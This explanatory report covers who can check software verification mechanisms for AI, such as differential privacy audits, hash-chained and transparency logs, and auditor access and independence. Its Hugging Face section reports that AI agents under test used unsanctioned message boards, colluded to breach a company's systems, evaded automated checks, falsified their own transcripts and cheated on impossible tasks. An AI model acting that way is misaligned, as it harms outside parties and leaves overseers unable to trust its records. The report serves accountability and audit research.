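# Who can check software verification mechanisms for AI systems

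## What software verification mechanisms are, and what checking them requires

Software verification mechanisms are programs and software-based methods that produce evidence for claims about AI systems. AI developers claim, for example, that a model is safe, that it treats different groups of people fairly, or that "user data is kept private". A developer can support the privacy claim with a technical guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Few customers can tell whether the guarantee holds, and most could not explain what it covers.

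*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) uses this example. The report, which had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, notes that few people understand many of these mechanisms well, and that a non-expert's idea of privacy may differ from the mathematical one. We therefore have to ask both what a mechanism can prove in theory and who is well placed to scrutinise it in practice.

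The report by Brundage and colleagues centers on verifiable claims, which are statements about an AI system or its developer that someone could show to be false and for which people can bring evidence. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to test. A promise to follow a published protocol for handling data is easier to test because a breach would leave evidence. Brundage and colleagues mostly sought evidence that makes a claim likely, and seldom expected certainty. They also acknowledged that narrow properties are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about. For example, the mechanisms used to support a claim that a system is "private" establish only narrower properties.

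The report sorts the ways of producing evidence into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms work on people and their incentives, for example through outside audits or rewards for reporting faults. Software mechanisms concern the properties of a particular AI system. Hardware mechanisms concern physical computers, such as chips with special security features. These categories overlap. Secure enclaves, for example, are isolated parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The report classes them as hardware, but an enclave is only as useful as the software inside it, so anyone checking a private AI service has to look at both.

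### The main mechanisms

An audit trail is a traceable record of the steps in building, testing or running a system; an aircraft's flight recorder produces one. Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. An auditor using these methods might discover that a model recognises wolves by the snow in the background.

Other mechanisms protect personal data. Differential privacy adds random noise, so that a published statistic or a trained model reflects patterns in a group but reveals little about any one member. In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a model together under the direction of a central server. Each keeps its raw data and sends out only updates to the model. This removes the central store of data that a thief or a curious employee could raid, but the finished model may still have memorised pieces of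 the raw data, so developers can combine the technique with differential privacy. Encrypted computation allows a company to train or run a model on data that stay encrypted throughout, but it requires more computing and communication. Brundage and colleagues thought it might also help auditors, since a developer could share a sensitive model with them with less risk of a leak.

Secure enclaves usually come with remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program is supposed to guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove cryptographically, without revealing the secret inputs, that they carried out a computation correctly. A developer could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while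 keeping the model secret.

### Using a mechanism and checking it

Using a mechanism to check a claim is different from checking the mechanism. For example, an investigator might use a self-driving car's logs as an audit trail to find out why it crashed, while an engineer might check that audit trail by trying to delete an entry without leaving a trace. If the engineer succeeds, the investigator's conclusions are much less reliable.

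The distinction is especially awkward for interpretability, because there is no ground truth to check explanations against. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that anyone who could reliably predict a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an interpretability tool. They worried that clear but misleading explanations would lead people to trust systems without good reason.

Checking a mechanism normally requires its builders to disclose how it works, and they sometimes have reason to hesitate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could confirm that others are keeping to an AI agreement, describes a trade-off. Publishing the technical details lets others stress-test the mechanism and come to trust it, but it also lets cheats look for ways to fool it, which is a serious problem if nobody has had time to make it fully secure. Cryptographers have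 long favored openness, holding that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### Four questions about a private system

Suppose the developer who claims to keep user data private has trained a model with differential privacy. Someone deciding whether to believe the claim has four questions to answer:

1. Does the formal property mean what users take it to mean?
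2. Does the design deliver that property?
3. Does the code follow the design?
4. Is that code what actually runs?

Differential privacy limits an outsider's ability to tell whether your record was in a dataset. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the outcome of an analysis will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. A parameter called epsilon sets how much the outcome may differ. Others can still learn things about you from the system, which users who hear that their data are private may well not expect. Suppose a model trained on medical records picks up that people who take a certain drug nearly always have diabetes. An insurer who knows that you take the drug can infer your illness. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the model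 would have learned the same thing from everyone else's records.

The guarantee also applies only to what the developer releases, so it does not protect data while the developer collects, stores and analyses them. Near and Darais noted that a leak of the raw data nullifies it. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to use differential privacy while its employees read users' messages. Vendors can also overstate the protection. When NIST released the final guidelines in March 2025, its example of a claim that organisations need help judging was a vendor's guarantee that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database.

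The design is the procedure that is supposed to produce the property, and a checker can examine it on paper. Brundage and colleagues illustrated the idea with a survey. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and let the second coin pick the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes three times in four, compared with one time in four for someone whose true answer is no. A single yes is therefore weak evidence about the person who gave it (epsilon here is the natural logarithm of that three-to-one ratio). But the surveyor can still estimate the fraction *p* of respondents whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of yeses is 1/4 + *p*/2.

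This design is easy to ruin even if the coin tosses are left unchanged. If an app asks the same person the same question every day, with fresh tosses each time, a person whose true answer is yes will typically have said yes fifteen times and no five times after twenty days. That record is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely to come from a true yes as from a true no, so the person has practically no privacy left even though each answer was noisy. Spotting mistakes of this kind requires someone who is comfortable with the proofs, but not access to the company's machines.

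Even a sound algorithm can be implemented incorrectly. Near and Darais compared implementing differential privacy to implementing cryptography, which is also hard to get right. NIST slides on the guidelines list buggy algorithms among the main hazards and describe bugs as easy to introduce and hard to detect. They are hard to detect because the output can look correct. If the programmer of the coin survey used a random number generator that an attacker could predict, the answers would look just as noisy and the totals would still be right, but the attacker would know exactly which answers were honest. Ordinary AI software also has faults that are hard to notice. Brundage and colleagues cited researchers who ran a code-analysis tool on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let wrong but plausible numbers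 into the model. To find faults like these, a checker needs the source code and the habit of looking for mistakes in it.

The company may also run different code from the code the checker read. Customers of an online service see its replies, which are poor evidence of what program produced them. Google's Project Oak, which Brundage and colleagues described in an appendix, was an attempt to solve this problem. Its source code is public, so any researcher, regulator or consumer group can read it. A machine running Oak uses remote attestation to show that the program it has loaded matches the published one. Outsiders can connect that program to the source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program file and can compare it with the one in use.

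Attestation depends on assumptions about the chip, and researchers have broken such assumptions in some cases. It also doesn't answer the earlier questions. An Oak system whose data policy allowed everything could pass attestation and protect nobody. If the developer trained a model last year and nobody arranged for evidence at the time, the checker has only the company's records of which code it used.

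A bad answer to any one of the four questions is enough to undermine the privacy claim, and each question calls for different expertise. People who study users, or lawyers, can assess what users understand by "private." A mathematician can check the proof, and a software reviewer can check the code. Checking the running system takes a specialist in hardware security to whom the company is willing to give access. Few people can do all four checks, so when an expert endorses a private AI system, it helps to know which questions the expert examined.

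### What a checker needs

Few people have the expertise to check these systems, and many of those best able to do so are likely to work for the companies that build them. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, privacy-preserving machine learning required skills beyond those of the typical AI developer, and its main adopters were large technology companies with their own specialists in both machine learning and cryptography.

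A checker also needs access to documents, code and sometimes the running system. For claims about a model, access can range from only its inputs and outputs to its full internal workings. Companies keep much of this confidential, often for legitimate reasons, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should have deep but secure access to non-public information.

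Checking also requires data and computing power. Testing whether a model has memorised its training data takes some of that data for comparison and many runs of the model, and repeating the training would take far more computing power. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues urged governments to fund computing power for academics, arguing that the gap with industry limited what outsiders could scrutinise. Shortages are still common. The UK AI Security Institute has drawn attention to a paper by its French counterpart, INESIA, on what evaluators should prioritise when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise.

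Independence is harder to define. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argued that audits can add to trust only if people trust the auditors, who need strong incentives to report accurately. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, asked that no leading AI company own or govern the organisations that evaluate it, and that no payment depend on what they find. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objected that the group's written standard cannot deal with the subtler pressure on evaluators to judge a model leniently in the hope of getting access to the next one. This objection is hard to answer while developers choose who gets access.

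Finally, a checker who finds a fault has to be free to report it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, lets developers point out confidential business information in its draft reports but does not let them remove unfavourable results. Not all checkers can insist on such terms. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports the researcher and auditor Deb Raji's complaint that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation.

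### The candidates

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA have signed a document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Quite different sorts of people could take on that work, or do it uninvited:

- Security consultancies review code and attack systems for a fee, with the owner's permission.
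- Accounting firms are used to inspecting confidential records and signing a public opinion on them, though their traditional subject is a company's finances.
- Non-profit evaluators such as SecureBio test models for particular dangers, sometimes before release.
- Academics look for flaws and publish them. Avin and colleagues credited academics and investigative journalists with much of what was known in 2021 about harms from AI, despite their limited access.
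- Bounty hunters are outsiders whom a company pays for the flaws they report, as Twitter did in 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm.
- State institutes are government bodies with technical staff who study and test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union.
- Regulators can set requirements and, where the law gives them the power, demand information that a company would prefer to keep.
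- Courts can order disclosure and hear experts, but judges are poorly placed to do the technical work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on US agencies' use of AI, points out that a court can confirm that an agency has produced its documentation but not that the documentation is accurate.

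## Checking audit trails and incident records

A developer's audit trails are among the documents that someone has to check for accuracy. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what a trail could contain over a model's life. The trail begins with the sources and licences of the training data. For each training run, it includes the versions of the code and dataset, the settings and the test results. After release, it shows which model was live, with which instructions and filters, and can include the model's outputs or summaries of them. It also covers human decisions, such as who approved a release or waived a normal safeguard, and why.

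In their example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version gave the advice and who approved it. At many companies, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. An audit trail would put it in one place, but the bank would still have to find out why the chatbot gave bad advice, since a trail shows the order of events and not their causes.

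AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account, need fuller records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the user's prompts, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and logs from the software that connects the model to its tools. A coding agent might fail to fix a bug because that software didn't pass on every error message, and an investigator who saw only the model's answers would probably blame the model.

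### Hash chains

A company can easily edit a log on its own server. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built, each entry's fingerprint depends on its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses a fixed word in place of a previous fingerprint.

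Suppose a developer's log has three entries, with invented and much shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: training of model B ends | START | 4a7 |
| 2 | Tuesday: model B fails 12 of 100 safety tests | 4a7 | c19 |
| 3 | Wednesday: head of safety approves model B for release | c19 | e52 |

After an accident, an employee changes the 12 in entry 2 to a 2. An auditor then recomputes every fingerprint in the chain. Entry 1 gives 4a7, as it should. Entry 2 now gives 80d instead of c19, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the entry.

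A cleverer employee would replace c19 with 80d, but entry 3 still contains c19 as its previous fingerprint, so the mismatch only moves down a line. If the employee recomputed entry 3 as well, the whole chain would be consistent but would end in a different fingerprint from e52. The auditor can catch this only if somebody outside the company kept a copy of e52, called a checkpoint, on Wednesday. Without a checkpoint, the employee could also delete entry 3, and the other two entries would still verify. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log is therefore too strong if there is no checkpoint.

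### Transparency logs

Replaying a chain is slow when the log is long, and the auditor has to see many entries to check one. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The log's operator computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a new fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. The operator publishes this last fingerprint, called the root.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator combines the fingerprints of A and B into AB, those of C and D into CD, and then AB and CD into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the checker C itself, the fingerprint of D, and AB. The checker computes C's fingerprint, combines it with D's to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the published root. The checker never sees the contents of A, B or D, which is useful if they concern other customers.

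Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. Proving that an entry is in the log takes two fingerprints for a log of four entries, ten for 1,024, and about 20 for a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The common SHA-256 function produces 32-byte fingerprints, so 20 of them take up 640 bytes.

A transparency log is a public log of this kind. Anyone with the root and an entry's proof can check that entry on an ordinary computer. The log's operator also supplies consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged, with any new ones at the end. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so the people monitoring the log need to compare the roots they receive. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. *Right to History*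 (2026), which proposes transparency logs for the actions of AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates. Developers can use the same structure to publish the software images behind private AI services.

### Events that nobody logged

In the example of the log with three entries, the developer could have run a second batch of safety tests on Tuesday afternoon, in which model B did much worse, without anyone logging the result. Every fingerprint would still match, and the last one would still be e52, as in the outside copy, so the auditor would find no fault. A Merkle tree would not help either, because it can prove that an entry is in the log but not that every event has an entry.

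The log also doesn't show whether the 12 failures were trivial or alarming, or whether the head of safety looked at them before approving the release. The auditor can use cryptography to determine whether anyone has altered the records since the checkpoint, but needs help from someone who knows the company from the inside to judge whether the records are complete and what they mean. Such a person might know, for instance, that the tests always run in two batches.

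*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a checker can't use an agent's log alone to confirm that the agent followed a rule, however well the company seals the log. An agent might take two permitted actions and log both, or it might also take a forbidden action and leave that one out. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict, even though "the agent followed the rule" is false in the second case. Refuting the claim is easier, because one proven violation is enough.

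Checkers can compare the agent's log with a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that uses an agent to email documents and claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain pass verification. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent one without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, but the two records don't show which. For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that someone apparently clicked in a chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this refutes the firm's claim. No record could show what the person who clicked thought they were agreeing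 to.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the idea on real agent software. The program that runs an agent, called its harness, usually writes the log too. The researchers made one harness falsify its log during the run, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 because the falsehoods were there before the harness sealed the log. Similar gaps arise without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejects some of the model's replies and logs neither the reply nor the rejection.

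Reading a record carefully is a less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original versions separately. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Panels of three human annotators, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers then mechanically compared records with a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, which was kept outside the harness. On a set of runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

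Agent software seldom keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

The value of a second record also depends on whom it is independent of. In Zhao's example, the gateway is independent of the agent, but the same firm runs both. When a business runs an agent on another company's model, the model's provider can hold a separate copy of every exchange. In the *Hearsay* experiments, one provider's copy matched the researchers' ledger byte for byte. An AI developer that runs its own agents on its own model holds all these records, so outsiders depend on its staff to tell them which records exist and to hand them over.

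### Who may read the logs

Standards for logging are being introduced, but they mostly cover what a system should record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. In September 2026, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident records of what agents do, but its minimum fields omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log that meets the minimum could therefore show that an agent sent a document without showing who received it.

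Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that investigators be able to request the full versions. In severe cases, investigators could also get access to the model's internal workings. But full logs contain users' private messages and company secrets. As a partial remedy, Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company publish signed references to its records, with fingerprints and short summaries, so that outsiders can check how the records connect without seeing everything in them.

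The logs may also no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Public databases of AI incidents are little help because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs.

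### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, who was working under contract to METR. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

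The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, on 30–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. The original plan was for a single visit of two days. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It agreed seven questions with OpenAI, and reached these preliminary answers:

1. Which models took part, and were they only for testing? About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.
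2. What instructions did the agents have? Each had a task from a benchmark that tests hacking skills, and a rule about which method it could use.
3. What did the agents do, and in what order? They set up their main message board, which OpenAI had not sanctioned, on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July.
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change? Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but such doubts rarely stopped them.
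5. Did they try to conceal their actions? They often tried to evade automated checks, but rarely wrote about hiding from people.
6. Did they collaborate? About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.
7. Did the benchmark contribute? Yes. Its authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had asked for this question.

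The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and the team could outline the scope and terms of its work. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text points out. The private version, which OpenAI saw, quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such quotes, so some of the others appear as paraphrases.

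The researchers could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This ruled out the obvious experiment of running the model again with different instructions to see whether it behaved differently. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Instead, the team asked OpenAI for datasets and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers about the incident and how the company had put the data together.

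Those datasets were far from complete. By the end of the first visit the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit the researchers tested this selection against a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and had the posting agent's transcript for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

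OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the set. The team concluded that it now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method was the same as checking an agent's log against a mail gateway's records, but here the second record existed by accident.

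The team discovered only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests. The agents falsified the entries as the system recorded the events, so a hash chain would have sealed the false entries along with the true ones. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When checked against known times, the estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

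Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. The team had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to spot-check this work, but found both the transcripts and the analysis hard to interpret. In their view, the agents were often unreliable and had much worse judgment than human researchers.

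Some errors were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In other cases, the agents were too lenient. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked by the team to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents on the message board had approved the act. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

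GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack itself. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Another company's model would be less likely to collude, but it might be just as credulous. In the *Hearsay* experiments, models from three companies all overrated their evidence. The share of citations they claimed were corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that actually were. METR's team still thought that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

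The team had the messages themselves, so its findings on the message board's existence and rough scale of traffic are fairly secure. The account of why agents joined the attack is weaker, because an AI agent sorted the motives of 100 of them and the researchers did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

The narrow scope is a more serious weakness. The Indian Express article quotes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, as saying that the outsiders had covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure revealed more about the incident's severity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period, and OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR's team did not see that report before publication, and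 checking it was outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI was not obliged to invite anyone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI's later agreements with outside assessors are also voluntary. METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting investigators in. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

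## Checking claims of differential privacy

METR's researchers had to judge the Hugging Face incident from records that OpenAI selected, but someone checking a claim of differential privacy can run an experiment. The claim sets a numerical limit on how much a computation may reveal, and a good enough attack can prove that limit wrong.

### What epsilon and delta bound

Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model with added noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

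Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If one person's data is added or removed, the probability of any result becomes at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) informally describes δ as the probability that the limit set by ε fails. Developers therefore choose a very small δ, such as one in 100,000.

A guessing game makes epsilon easier to interpret. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether your record goes into the training data. An attacker, who may know every other record, looks at the trained model and guesses how the coin fell. If delta is zero, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses this limit to test real systems.

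| Epsilon | Largest change in the probability of a result | Attacker's best chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.2 times | 55% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.99999% |

According to Near and Darais, experts broadly agree that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used larger values, up to 20, and it is less clear how much protection those give. Epsilons also add up, so if a company analyses the same data ten times with an epsilon of 0.1 each time, the total can reach 1.

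### What people take "private" to mean

Differential privacy is a narrower guarantee than privacy in the ordinary sense, which means that other people don't have the information. It allows conclusions about you that come from other people's data, as when the insurer infers diabetes from a drug.

Differential privacy also comes in degrees, measured by epsilon, whereas people usually talk about privacy as something you have or lack. A company can truthfully call a system differentially private when its epsilon is 16, a value so high that the formal guarantee barely limits an attacker.

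A checker also needs to know what unit of data the epsilon protects. A messaging app might apply an epsilon of 1 to each message, so someone who sends 50 messages could have a total epsilon of 50. Another app might apply an epsilon of 1 to everything a user ever sends, which is a far stronger promise. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with identical epsilons and deltas are not directly comparable if they protect different units.

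In their draft guidelines for NIST, they acknowledged that all this is hard to explain to non-experts. They suggested certification, so that people could rely on a guarantee without understanding its details, but a certifier would still need a way to test the guarantee.

### Auditing by attack

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on epsilon. A privacy audit gives a lower limit, by measuring how well an attack works:

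1. The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, called a canary, that is likely to leave a mark on a model.
2. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it.
3. An attack guesses, for each model, whether the canary was in the training data. A simple attack measures the model's error on the canary and guesses "in" if the error is low.
4. The auditor counts how often the attack says "in" when the canary was in (the true positive rate) and when it was out (the false positive rate).

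The inequality that defines differential privacy applies to any set of results, including the set of models for which the attack says "in". The true positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus delta. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose delta is zero and the attack has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. Epsilon must then be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A developer who claimed an epsilon of 1 would be wrong, because an epsilon of 1 would limit the true positive rate to about 2.7% at that false positive rate.

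The auditor can only estimate these rates, and the estimates can be off by chance. If they come from 1,000 models of each kind, accounting for this with standard confidence intervals reduces the lower limit from 3.0 to about 2.3, at 95% confidence. With 100 models of each kind, it falls to about 0.8, which would no longer refute the claim of 1. This is why traditional audits need so many training runs.

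An audit can refute a claim of differential privacy but can't confirm one. If the auditor's attack fails, the system may be private, or the auditor may have chosen a poor canary or a weak attack.

### The 2022 audit of Backpropagation Clipping

In 2022, six researchers at Google audited Backpropagation Clipping, a new method of training neural networks with differential privacy. Its inventors had published their code and claimed an epsilon of 0.21, with a delta of one in 100,000, for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis et al., 2022) reports that the method outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30.

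To make a canary, the auditors took a picture of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They had tried 25 pictures, training 1,000 models on each, and kept the one their attack detected best. They used another 2,000 models to choose the error below which they would guess "in". They then threw all these models away, because testing an attack on the models used to design it would make it look better than it is.

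For the audit itself, they trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and 100,000 on the same set plus the canary. The attack output "in" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and for 174 of the others. Those counts imply an epsilon of about 3.3. After allowing for chance, the auditors concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that the true epsilon was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

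They then looked for the cause in the code. Private training methods like this one cap how much any one example can influence an update to the model, and add noise in proportion to that maximum influence. The program averaged over each batch of 4,096 examples before applying the cap, so one example could still have the full influence the cap allowed. But it set the noise as if the cap came first, which would have made each example's influence 4,096 times smaller, so the noise was 4,096 times too weak.

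The inventors accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding the right amount of noise made the model considerably less accurate. They also knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. Expertise evidently offers little protection against such bugs, since two of the method's inventors, Near and Darais, went on to write NIST's guidelines.

Competition between methods may favour faulty ones. Lu, Munoz and colleagues point out in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) that lapses in privacy tend to improve accuracy, so anyone who picks the most accurate model at a given epsilon is likely to pick one with a bug.

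Tramèr and colleagues used far more models than they needed. They calculated that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed epsilon with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. A university student could do that. But the models were tiny, and the auditors had the inventors' code. They thought the analysis would have been significantly more complicated without it.

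### Auditing in one training run

A large model can cost millions of dollars to train once, so few developers would train it 1,000 times for an auditor. Nasr and colleagues reduced the number of runs to two by letting the auditor see every update to the model, so that each run supplies many measurements. The auditor also knows the shape of the noise, and can use the common results to work out how often rare leaks occur. The method exposed bugs that earlier audits had missed.

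Steinke and colleagues need only one training run because they test many canaries at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data. After the developer trains the model, the auditor ranks the canaries by how strongly the model's outputs suggest that each was included. The auditor then guesses that those at the top were included and those at the bottom were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

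Suppose the auditor guesses on 100 canaries and gets 90 right. If epsilon were 1, the expected score would be at most 73. From the score of 90, the auditor can estimate epsilon as ln(90/10), or about 2.2, and after allowing for luck can be 95% confident that it is at least 1.6.

When Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4, they obtained a lower limit of 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The gap between the limits may exist because the training leaked less than the proof allows, or because the audit missed some of the leakage.

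Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, whose work first appeared in 2025, showed that one-run audits can miss a great deal. They considered three procedures that have no differential privacy at all (epsilon is infinite) but that a one-run audit can barely tell from perfectly private ones:

- A procedure picks one person at random and publishes their record. The auditor learns everything about that person and nothing about the others, and needs to guess about many people to get a statistically useful score.
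- A procedure publishes the whole dataset on rare occasions and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably fall on one of the other occasions.
- Each record is a 0 or a 1, and a procedure publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other records could work out yours. The auditor has chosen all the records by coin toss and doesn't know any of them, so the answer is useless.

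The third problem, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, also affects the standard method of private training, because that method adds up the influence of many examples. They simulated it with an epsilon of 2 and gave the auditor every advantage, including a view of every update. The auditor's lower limit on epsilon averaged 0.49, or 0.62 with a better arrangement of canaries. The auditor made only 100 guesses, but that explains only part of the shortfall, because an auditor who got 88 right, about the most an epsilon of 2 allows on average, would have reported a limit of about 1.5.

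The simulation was an illustration and did not use a realistic model, but it gives a reason to be suspicious of a developer who advertises a low number from a one-run audit as the amount of leakage. Keinan and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor privacy. As a partial remedy, they propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess. This reduces interference because the auditor gradually learns what the other records were.

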